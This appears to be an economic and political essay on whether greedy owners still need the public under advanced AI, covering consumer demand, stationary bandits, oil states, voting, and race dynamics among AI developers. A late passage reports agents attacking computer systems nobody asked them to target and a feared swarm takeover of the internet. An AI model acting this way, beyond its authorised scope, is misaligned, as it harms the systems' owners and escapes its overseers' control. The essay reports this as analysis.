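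Companies run by AI could trade with each other instead. For example, an automated mine could sell copper to a robot factory, which could sell robots to a power company, which could sell electricity to the mine. None of them would need a customer who earns wages. The owners could spend their profits on yachts or on building more mines. cousin_it suggests that the aim of such an economy might simply be growth, with each company using its income to take over more territory.

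In *When AIs become consumers*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2025) describes a similar economy. He asks who will buy products when people have no jobs, and answers that technology companies could sell energy, memory and computing power to AIs, which would pay with what they earned by working for other companies. Rushkoff attributes this plan to the very rich, but offers little evidence that many of them have it. The trade itself is plausible, since companies already buy electricity and computing for their AI systems.

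This would be bad for most people, and perhaps for the owners too. cousin_it compares humans to small animals living among automated factories. The animals offer twigs in return for water but get none, because the factories can use the water to make something more valuable. When a commenter said that robots would build yachts for billionaires, another replied that robots might build yachts for other robots and not need billionaires either. So a greedy owner who wants to do without customers should first make sure he can keep control of the machines.

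### When people's spending still matters

Owners have the strongest reason to worry about losing customers while people can still do useful work. In a slump, both workers and machines are idle. Suppose a rehired worker, paid 60, can use an idle machine to make goods worth 100. The owner gains 40, and so benefits from having enough customers to restart the machine. Once AI can run the machine for 10, the owner no longer needs the worker. The owner may still need someone to buy the goods, unless the factory can make something that the owner or another company wants.

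That change could take years. A factory designed for family cars can't start making parts for data centres next week, and an empty shopping centre may be worth very little. In the layoff trap, firms can't change what they make, so every lost sale hurts them. This assumption is reasonable for a sudden wave of layoffs, but becomes less realistic as owners build new factories for different buyers.

The model also leaves out much of what happens to the money that firms stop paying in wages. In the ten-firm example, the 100 that the worker used to receive now goes to the AI's supplier, who gets 60, and the firm's owner, who gets 40. If they spend all of it, total spending doesn't fall, although firms may sell fewer family cars and more data centres. If they hoard it, total spending falls and a slump becomes likely.

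Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend some of their profits on the industry's own products. When AI costs 60, this spending can't solve the problem, because the owners save only 40 and the industry loses 50. When AI costs 30, they would have to spend at least 71% of what they save. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think studying a single industry understates the problem, since people who lose their jobs buy less from every industry. They are right if the owners hold on to most of their gains. But if the owners invest heavily in other industries, a single-industry model could overstate the problem.

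Debt gives some owners another reason to care about the public's income. A bank that has granted a 25-year mortgage has already lent the money, and the borrower needs an income to repay it. The bank therefore benefits if its borrowers stay in work, especially if someone else pays their wages. But this reason lasts only as long as the existing loans do, since the bank can refuse to make new ones.

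A sudden collapse in spending could hurt even owners who sell nothing to the public. In February 2026, the newsletter Citrini Research imagined a memo from June 2028, quoted in Quartz, in which unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its peak. Such a crash could ruin someone who had borrowed against shares, even if an economy of machines would later have made those shares extremely valuable. Even very greedy owners might therefore support wage subsidies or a temporary basic income.

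People could still lose their income once the old debts are gone and owners have rebuilt their factories for other buyers. Owners might then pay them to prevent unrest, but not because they need customers.

### Which owners need the public

A supermarket chain needs millions of people who can afford groceries, and a landlord of ordinary flats needs tenants who can pay the rent. Companies that sell advertising also depend on the public's spending, but less directly. A shoe company pays Google or Meta to show its ads to people who might buy shoes, and would pay much less to reach people with no money.

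Chipmakers, power companies, data centre owners and some AI companies sell mainly to other businesses. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic valued the work done by knowledge workers worldwide in 2025 at more than $40 trillion (quoted in Scherer 2026, *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*). The company says its near-term opportunity is to make those workers more productive. But it could also gain if employers cut staff and spent part of the savings on AI.

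But many of those employers still sell to the public. A bank may pay for AI to process mortgage applications, but it will stop if nobody can afford a mortgage. The AI company would then need other buyers, such as armies, drug companies or other AI companies. An owner can therefore depend on ordinary customers without selling them anything, and may not find out how much it depends on them until they stop buying.

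The owners who most need the public as customers, such as supermarket heirs, often have little control over AI. Google, Meta and Amazon are exceptions, because they build AI and earn a great deal from consumers. They have the most reason to worry about widespread layoffs, but each would lose business to the others if it stopped selling AI to employers.

### Jobs and spending in 2026

There is no good evidence that AI layoffs reduced total consumer spending in 2026, mainly because the expected wave of layoffs didn't come. Several well-known companies cited AI when they announced large job cuts (Cameron 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). But in early November, the four-week average of new US unemployment claims was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace more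 workers after 2027, and one of them estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition.

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI and found no statistically significant effect on job advertisements or layoffs. The effects may be larger for people starting their careers. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research think AI may be partly responsible.

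American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hourly wages had risen 3% in a year while prices had risen 3.7% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before. These figures don't show how much of the weak hiring was due to AI, and Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs that month.

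People might also cut their spending because they fear losing their jobs. Hartley and colleagues found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years, and they cite earlier research showing that people change their consumption when they expect a layoff. Workers who cut spending out of fear would save more, but the Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that those who feared losing their jobs to AI were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their pay. This doesn't mean they felt free to spend, since many of them may have had no money to spare. PYMNTS's *New Data* (2026) reports that weak hiring was leading consumers to put off major purchases even though layoffs were low.

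American consumption grew by 2% in 2025, and EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026) cites an estimate that rising stock-market wealth accounted for about half of that growth. AI accounts for only part of that wealth, but if the estimate is right, shops already depend heavily on customers who own shares, and a fall in AI companies' share prices could hurt sales before layoffs do.

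## Whether owners and rulers still need workers and consent

Ordinary people are useful to the powerful as workers, taxpayers and soldiers as well as customers. Greedy rulers have often kept the peace and built roads because a prosperous population paid more tax. Some have given people the vote because refusing it was dangerous. If rulers still have those reasons when they no longer need human labour, greed alone might keep most people fairly well off. Otherwise, people will have to rely on existing laws or goodwill.

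### The bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang ruled part of China. He taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money, but he also fought roving bandits, and most of his subjects seem to have preferred him to the bandits. The economist Mancur Olson uses Feng's example in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) to explain how greed can produce government. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit, and his victims stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and drives the others out, whom Olson calls a "stationary bandit", does better by taking a regular share, because people who can keep the rest have a reason to work.

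The stationary bandit gains when the country grows richer, so he will pay for some of the things that enrich it. Suppose a ruler takes half of everything people produce and spends an amount *G* on schools and order. If people produce 20√*G*, the ruler keeps

10√*G* − *G*

which is largest when *G* is 25. People then produce 100. The ruler collects 50, spends 25 and keeps 25, while the people keep the other 50. Spending one more unit would add slightly less than two to output, and the ruler's half of that wouldn't cover the cost. Someone who wanted the whole country to be as rich as possible would spend 100, and people would produce 200. The greedy ruler provides much less than that, but he does provide schools and order. Olson and the economist Martin McGuire worked out the theory formally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, a paper from 1996.

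The ruler also has to expect to stay in power for restraint to benefit him. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to fall in five years would collect only 50 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the mill. If he expects to reign for 20 years, he would collect 200 and gains more by leaving it alone. Olson thinks this gave subjects good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king", and that they could also benefit if the king cared about passing the throne to his son.

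### When people's work loses its value

If AI makes people's work worth a fifth as much, they produce only 4√*G*. The ruler keeps 2√*G* − *G*, which is largest when *G* is 1. People then produce 4 and keep 2. Their income falls by 96% rather than 80%, because the ruler also stops paying for most of the schools and order that made them productive.

Machines might meanwhile bring the ruler 1,000 a year. If they earn the same whether or not children can read, that income doesn't change how much he should spend on schools, but it does make it easier for him to afford generosity. Going back to spending 25 would leave him 16 worse off, which is 1.6% of what the machines bring in. A ruler who slightly liked or feared his subjects might pay that.

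A very rich ruler could still find other uses for the money. Olson points out that a dictator's spending isn't limited by how much one person can eat or wear. He says dictators cost their countries most through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. The ruler would also keep paying for whatever the machines need, such as power lines, good roads between factories, and courts that enforce contracts between companies, but might fund hardly any schools.

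Under advanced AI, a long reign would not help the public much either. A ruler whom AI had cured of ageing would have good reason to look after the country's productive assets, but those would be machines. He might even stop investing in people before AI can replace them. Suppose that schooling a child costs 100 and, starting in ten years, raises the tax the child pays by 10 a year. Over a 40-year career, the ruler gets back 400. If he expects AI to take over the work 15 years from now, he gets back only 50, so he would save money by closing the school today. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies and individuals to reason the same way and invest less in human skills that AI may soon replace, which will make people easier to replace.

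Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects his cattle and gives them water. A rancher who finds a better business no longer needs the herd, and may want the pasture for something else. Olson also notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. By the same reasoning, the owners of advanced AI would gain little by forcing people to work, but they might still want the land people live on.

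### The example of oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work, such as oil. The "resource curse" is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse in the long run than others. The economist Paul Krugman calls it a "familiar though controversial proposition". One explanation is that a ruler who can sell oil gains little from an educated population. The "intelligence curse" applies this idea to AI. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies, and the companies would sell mainly to governments and to each other, so neither would profit from investing in people.

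Rich countries are still a long way from this. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. But a country could move towards the Saudi position without any government choosing it, if wages shrank and AI companies' profits grew.

Some countries have found oil without being ruined by it. Norway was already a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption when it discovered oil, and it put the money into a public fund that is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. The Democratic Republic of Congo has enormous mineral wealth, yet nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to prove much, but the economists Masi and Ricciuti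 studied many oil discoveries and found that most countries became less democratic afterwards, while those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog point out that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil money build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he needed his subjects' loyalty even though he had little need for their taxes.

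### Votes as a concession

Acemoglu and Robinson think fear of losing power explains much of the spread of voting, and their theory of rulers who block technology rests on the same fear. In their 2000 paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, they argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote, instead of just giving them money, because a frightened elite can't make a believable promise to keep paying once the unrest passes.

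Suppose a revolution would be worth 50 to the poor, and the rich offer them 10 a year not to revolt. The poor can threaten the government this year because of a slump, but they won't be able to once it ends. They expect the rich to stop paying then, so the offer is worth only 10 to them and they revolt. If they get the vote instead, they can tax the rich 10 every year. Over ten years that is worth 100, which is more than they would gain from a revolution, so they don't revolt. The rich pay more than they would have liked but keep most of what they own. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British electorate in 1832, said the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

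A basic income that owners pay only to prevent revolt, like the one the LessWrong commenter predicted, has the same weakness as the offer of 10 a year. The owners would have no reason to keep paying once they felt safe. People who want a lasting income should therefore ask for something hard to take back, and ask while they can still cause trouble.

Olson doubts that suffering often leads to revolution, since rebels face a collective action problem too. In his account, democracy emerges when several powerful groups fight and none can defeat the others. After England's civil wars and the revolution of 1688–89, the victors agreed on a Parliament that included them all. They also protected themselves from each other with independent judges and a Bill of Rights. Other people got the vote much later, partly because suppressing them was expensive and partly because some existing voters profited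 from dealing with them.

If the right to vote depends mainly on the threat of revolt, it will be in danger when machines can put down revolts. If it depends on a balance among the powerful, it might survive as long as nobody controls all the best AI. But a balance among the powerful did very little for most people in 1689, when only a small minority could vote.

Automation would also give owners a new reason to dislike elections. Olson argues that a ruling majority normally taxes less than a dictator, because its members also earn money in the market. In his example, a dictator takes a third of national income in tax. The last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars, which loses him one dollar of revenue, so he breaks even. A majority that also earns a third of national income would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would choose a lower tax. Voters who earned nothing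 would have no earnings to lose, and would want to tax AI companies as heavily as a dictator would. A greedy owner might therefore tolerate democracy while most voters have jobs, but try to weaken it before they lose them.

### Soldiers and officials

At present, a ruler who wants to take away people's rights needs other people's help. Kulveit and colleagues explain that a government can't treat its soldiers and police too badly, or harm too much of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

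Suppose a crackdown depends on 100 commanders, each of whom has a 2% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that they all obey is 13%. If the crackdown instead depends on three people who control an army of drones, the chance is 94%. Real commanders watch each other, so they are more likely to obey together or refuse together than this calculation assumes. Even so, a ruler who needs only three people can choose them more carefully than one who needs 100.

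Some heads of AI companies share this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that his main fear about autonomous weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". In a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he added that trained soldiers are more likely than a drone army to object to unlawful orders. He wants the law to give courts and legislatures oversight of such weapons. Engineers could also build machines that refuse illegal orders, but that would protect the public only if the ruler couldn't have them rebuilt.

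Governments depend on civilian officials too. A clerk can overlook a minor offence or leak evidence of serious wrongdoing to a newspaper. AI systems that did the clerk's job and stayed under the government's control would do neither unless somebody designed them to. They could also monitor the population closely enough for the government to stop protests before they began.

Ordinary people could lose their influence even if nobody plans a dictatorship. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can function without human work. Each ministry or company might replace its staff simply because AI was better or cheaper. Eventually, institutions could ignore what people wanted and still work well. In a milder version of this future, people live comfortably and still vote, but their votes change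 very little. In a worse one, AI companies outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Today's owners might lose control along with everyone else, so the outcome doesn't depend on how greedy they are.

### When persuasion is cheap

A ruler who still needs votes might be able to get them without giving voters what they want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change people's minds. In the model, large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones, and the elite knows that its own aims may change.

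For example, suppose that moving opinion by *x* percentage points costs *x*², and that the elite gains 500 each year it gets its way. It wants a policy that 70% of people already support, but there is an even chance that it will want the opposite next year. It would then have to move opinion by 20 points, at a cost of 400, so its expected cost if it does nothing now is 200. If it instead spends 44 now to lower support to about 63%, next year's expected cost falls to 89, for a total of 133. The elite therefore benefits from dividing a public that already agrees with it, because moving a more evenly divided public to the other side costs less.

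A larger majority is safer. Overturning 90% support would cost 1,600, so the elite wouldn't try. But if AI made persuasion ten times cheaper, it would cost 160, and even an overwhelming majority against the elite couldn't count on getting its way.

Kunievsky finds that competition between two elites can reduce polarisation, because each may try to build a solid majority that the other can't afford to overturn. The elites in the model need not be greedy, and a well-meaning government could use the same methods to win support for a good policy. The model also leaves out persuasion by anyone else. If trade unions and local newspapers could use AI to persuade people just as cheaply, they might undo some of the elites' influence.

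### Law, habit and rival owners

Existing institutions might continue to protect people after the original reasons for those institutions have gone. Retired people do little paid work and can't go on strike, but they vote, and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. Norway's experience with oil also suggests that a democracy can handle a huge new source of income if its institutions are already sound. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needed Norwegians to work on its oil rigs and in its police. No country has yet tested whether a democracy can last when hardly anyone's work is necessary.

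Owners may also want the rule of law for their own protection. Amodei notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, which would be roughly $600 billion today. Musk's fortune is already larger, but a government with an automated army could take it. A billionaire who fears the government or another billionaire has good reason to support independent courts, much as the victors of 1689 did.

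Such courts protect people who own something. A general rule against confiscation would help a pensioner with a few shares as well as the founder of an AI company, but it wouldn't provide an income for anyone who owned nothing. It might not even protect customary rights. In roughly the century after 1750, the British Parliament, which landowners dominated, passed thousands of acts that enclosed common land, and many villagers lost the right to graze animals or gather fuel there.

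Rivalry protects the public even less if each rival has separate territory. Olson warns that a balance of power can produce several small dictatorships instead of one democracy, unless the competing groups are too mixed together to divide the country between them. Amodei fears the same outcome worldwide, with several powers that can't defeat each other but can each repress their own people. Unlike the American and Chinese governments, AI companies in California have to share a legal system, so they might prefer fair courts to constant fighting.

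### What AI leaders have proposed

Several of the people who stand to gain most from AI have called for sharing the proceeds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei supports higher taxes on the rich or on AI companies specifically. He says that extreme inequality morally justifies this, but he also appeals to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". Earl Grey similarly defended the 1832 Reform Act as a way to prevent revolution.

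The appeal works only while the public is a threat to the rich. In the same essay, Amodei writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that the social contract may fail if it no longer does. A greedy billionaire who agreed might oppose the tax and wait for the mob to lose its power. Amodei's advice is more persuasive to someone who expects a mob to form before drones can suppress it. He also appeals to conscience, and says that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, far more than the 10% Alexander assumed for Amodei.

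In June, Amodei suggested that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the level of unemployment. At 5%, it recommends letting more people open publicly supported investment accounts and allowing those accounts to hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it recommends expanding unemployment insurance and considering paying firms to replace workers more gradually. It proposes basic income and public wealth funds only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. In November 2026, US unemployment was 4%.

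OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes moving taxes away from wages and towards company profits and capital gains. Lichtenberg's *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* (2026) reports that the document also suggests taxes on automated labour and a public fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would distribute its returns to citizens. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposed a four-day week with no loss of pay. A shorter week would preserve jobs as well as incomes, so it is one of the few ideas here that would prolong something like the present economy.

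Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wants to tax capital gains at the same rate as wages and use the money to abolish federal income tax for people who earn less than $100,000. Musk predicts a "universal high income" (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). Altman now favours collective ownership, which he told *The Atlantic* in May could take the form of a public wealth fund or a share of computing power for everyone.

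Politicians have taken up the idea of ownership too. *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the AI companies. President Trump spoke the same month of "giving back something to the public", according to Fortune (2026). The companies might welcome a smaller public stake for selfish reasons. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owned shares in them would lose money whenever it restrained them.

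### Proposals and actual laws

Proposing a policy commits a company to very little until the policy becomes law. OpenAI doesn't specify in its paper how high the tax on companies should be. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that it makes OpenAI look responsible while the company keeps building without rules.

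Alongside its proposals, Anthropic has committed $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme. The research might help to design a good tax, but neither sum is for a campaign to pass one. The company also says it intends to give its proposals on AI testing and job losses "substantial financial backing". Amodei says it supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require AI companies to be open about safety but do not redistribute money.

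Rich people have reacted differently to taxes that might soon apply to them. In April 2026, Khosla was fighting a California proposal for a one-time 5% tax on residents with more than $1 billion. By some estimates, billionaires had already moved more than $1 trillion out of the state in anticipation. Lichtenberg reports that Google's founders, Page and Brin, had taken steps to cut their ties with California. A 5% tax on their fortunes as of December would be about $23 billion. President Biden's earlier plan to tax gains on unsold assets led the investor Marc Andreessen to back Trump.

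Opposing one tax doesn't prove that someone opposes all redistribution. Khosla says the Californian tax would raise money once and permanently damage the state's tax base, and the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, also opposed it. Khosla's own plan would avoid that damage because it is federal, and people can't escape a federal tax by moving to Texas. But Congress would have to pass it, and Khosla predicts only that major tax reform will come before 2040, so an owner who wanted to seem generous without paying soon could support the same plan.

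The form of redistribution also affects how long it would last. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state becomes the main distributor of wealth from AI, people will depend on a government that no longer needs them. Even a generous public fund could create this problem, because a later government could cut the payments in an ordinary budget. Shares in citizens' own names would be somewhat safer, since the government would have to confiscate them openly, and billionaires would have reason to object to the precedent.

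## Why actors who prefer delay may still speed up

Suppose everyone who runs an advanced AI company wants the present economy to last another 20 years. They could still end it in five, because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals, and perhaps any influence over what comes next. The companies will act on their shared preference only if each expects the others to slow down too.

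### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Imagine two developers that each decide once a year whether to hold back or press ahead. The table shows how much the year is worth to a developer, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Press ahead | 5 | 2.5 |

Both developers would rather hold back together, for 3 points each, than press ahead together, for 2.5. But if only one presses ahead, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each therefore does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, and they end up with 2.5 each. Employers are in a similar position when they replace so many workers that every employer ends up poorer.

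Developers can keep this race going out of fear, even without greed. If pressing ahead alone were worth only 2.8, neither developer would want to overtake the other. But a developer would still press ahead if it saw more than a 7% chance that its rival was about to.

The table's values also hold only if a developer can control what it builds. If pressing ahead alone had more than a 40% chance of leaving the winner with nothing, it would be worth less than 3 on average, and a developer that trusted its rival to hold back would do the same. Some of the disagreement about whether a race is avoidable is therefore about whether people can control advanced AI.

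### When restraint can last

Developers that face each other year after year can punish a breach. Suppose each holds back until the other breaks the agreement, and then presses ahead for ever. Let *δ* be the weight a developer gives to next year relative to this one. Holding back is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. Breaking the agreement brings 5 this year and 2.5 in every later year, which is worth 5 + 2.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good if

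*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8

A developer may give next year little weight because it is impatient or because it thinks the economic game may be over by then. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a yearly chance *h* that the game ends, next year's weight is 0.95 × (1 − *h*). If *h* is 10%, restraint is worth 20.7 and a breach 19.7, so the agreement holds. It fails once *h* exceeds about 16%, a level at which the game would last about six more years on average. At 20%, for example, restraint is worth 12.5 and a breach 12.9.

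Expecting the transition soon therefore weakens the cooperation that would delay it. Developers who think it is 50 years away have many years of shared profits to protect, while those who expect it in three years have little to lose by breaking the agreement. If two developers both knew the exact final year, neither would hold back at all. Nobody could punish a breach in that year, so both would press ahead. They would then have nothing to lose by pressing ahead the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present.

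This calculation treats the hazard as the same whatever the developers do. Restraint is more attractive if it lowers the hazard. If the hazard is 30% in any year when either developer presses ahead, the agreement can survive as long as the hazard is no more than about 26% in years when both hold back.

However, the calculation leaves out any prize for being ahead when the game ends. At a hazard of 10%, a developer that breaks the agreement has a 10% chance of the game ending during its year alone in the lead. If finishing first is worth an extra 12 points, that chance is worth 1.2 points, which is more than the advantage of restraint at this hazard (less than 1 point). Twelve points is only the value of four years of mutual restraint. A founder who expects the leader to own most of the future economy would value finishing first far more than that.

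A threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because the punisher loses half a point a year by carrying it out. Both sides would eventually gain by making peace, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less to fear from a breach. At a hazard of 10%, retaliation has to last at least eight years to deter a breach, about twice as long as ChatGPT had existed by the end of 2026.

The other developer must also be able to see the breach. If it stays secret for two years, the offender collects 5 points twice, and the agreement fails once the hazard reaches about 6%, instead of 16%. If rivals notice within six months, the agreement can survive a hazard of up to about a third. Good inspectors can therefore help sustain an agreement even when the developers expect a short future.

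### Rivals who cut corners

Developers can also speed up by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

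A team that wins without causing a disaster gets 1 point, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway. Gain and cost are equal when

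*s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*)

and teams choose complete safety if this is 1 or more. With *µ* at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2.

The next table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
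|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity both raise the risk. Knowing how the teams compare raises it too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a larger lead makes the leader more careful.

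Extra rivals can sometimes reduce the risk. When capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Enmity is close to 1 for a founder who wants to be the one who builds superintelligence, and close to 0 for a pension fund with equal stakes in every developer. The fund would like all the developers to be careful, but it doesn't run the laboratories. A greedy owner's attitude to safety may therefore depend on whether they own one AI company or a small share of each.

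The teams in this model put no value on the years before AI arrives. They also can't wait, make agreements or punish each other, so even a team that wanted to prolong the present economy would have no way to do so. The model is therefore better at explaining why a developer would be reckless than why one wouldn't slow down.

The truce described above also faces a difficulty, because it needs developers to see what their rivals are doing. An inspector should ideally report whether a company has broken its promise without revealing how close the company is to winning, but the same evidence often shows both. In November 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had unusually good access to the company and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR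 had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

### Investors who ride a bubble

Investors face a related problem when they hold an asset they expect to crash. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), the economists Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier ask why professionals who know a share is overpriced don't sell it at once. In their model, investors discover the bubble at different times, and none knows how many others have already noticed. No investor can bring the price down alone. The price collapses once enough have sold, and until then holding the share is profitable, so each investor keeps it and hopes to sell just before the rest.

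Holding a share is worthwhile for an investor as long as the extra return is larger than the expected loss from a crash. If the price grows at 20% a year, a safe investment pays 4%, and a crash would halve the share's value, holding is worthwhile until the yearly chance of a crash reaches about 32% (the 16% extra return divided by the 50% loss).

A property heir who would prefer a world without AGI, and who expects AI to make money useless in ten years, might still help fund its development by buying shares in AI companies. Those shares may be the best investment available until then, and refusing to buy them would barely slow the technology.

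Greed can end the present economy sooner, because money invested in building AI brings the transition closer. This is an important difference from a bubble, which investors keep going by staying in, since it would burst if they sold.

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, investors can sell their shares for cash, which keeps its value after the crash. Cash may be no safer than AI shares for someone who sells just before the transition. No shareholder in the model is large enough to make a company change course, but a few founders and investors have that much influence over AI companies.

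### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Someone who slows AI down may want to preserve the present economy, gain an advantage over a rival or make AI less dangerous. A person who wants to preserve the economy is likely to resist AI even after tests show that it is safe. A company that wants an advantage is likely to change its mind about limits when its position in the race changes. Someone who fears a disaster is likely to accept limits that cost them money, and to support relaxing them when the danger falls.

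Developers moved quickly in most of what they did in these two years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. AP (2026) reported in November METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

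These figures are consistent with developers who would welcome a truce and with developers who simply want to win. Their reactions to a rival's setback would reveal more about their motives. If a competitor visibly slowed down, a company racing out of fear could ease off, but an ambitious one would see a chance to pull ahead.

Developers keep some finished models to themselves. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes a chart of Anthropic's progress that includes three internal models from August, September and November 2026. None had been released to the public by early December, and the November model scored well above the company's best public one. This could be the pause before deployment that a cautious selfish person would want. But if Anthropic's researchers use those models to build better ones, the pause delays public access without delaying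 development.

Outsiders could check whether a company had really slowed down if they knew how it used its computers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if developers coordinate the pace of development. A company that slowed down should devote less computing power to making its next model more capable, while one that only held back its products would not need to shift any.

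### A company that wants everyone to slow down

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer with the preferences in the first table. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

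Under Amodei's plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed on its own only to giving evaluators that access. The limits on progress depend on other companies, and Amodei says a coordinated slowdown could gain time without giving up commercial advantage or America's lead.

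Anthropic behaves as someone in the developers' dilemma should. It offers the inspection that a truce would need, but waits for others before it stops pressing ahead. Amodei adds that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. It can therefore also hinder an agreement to go slowly.

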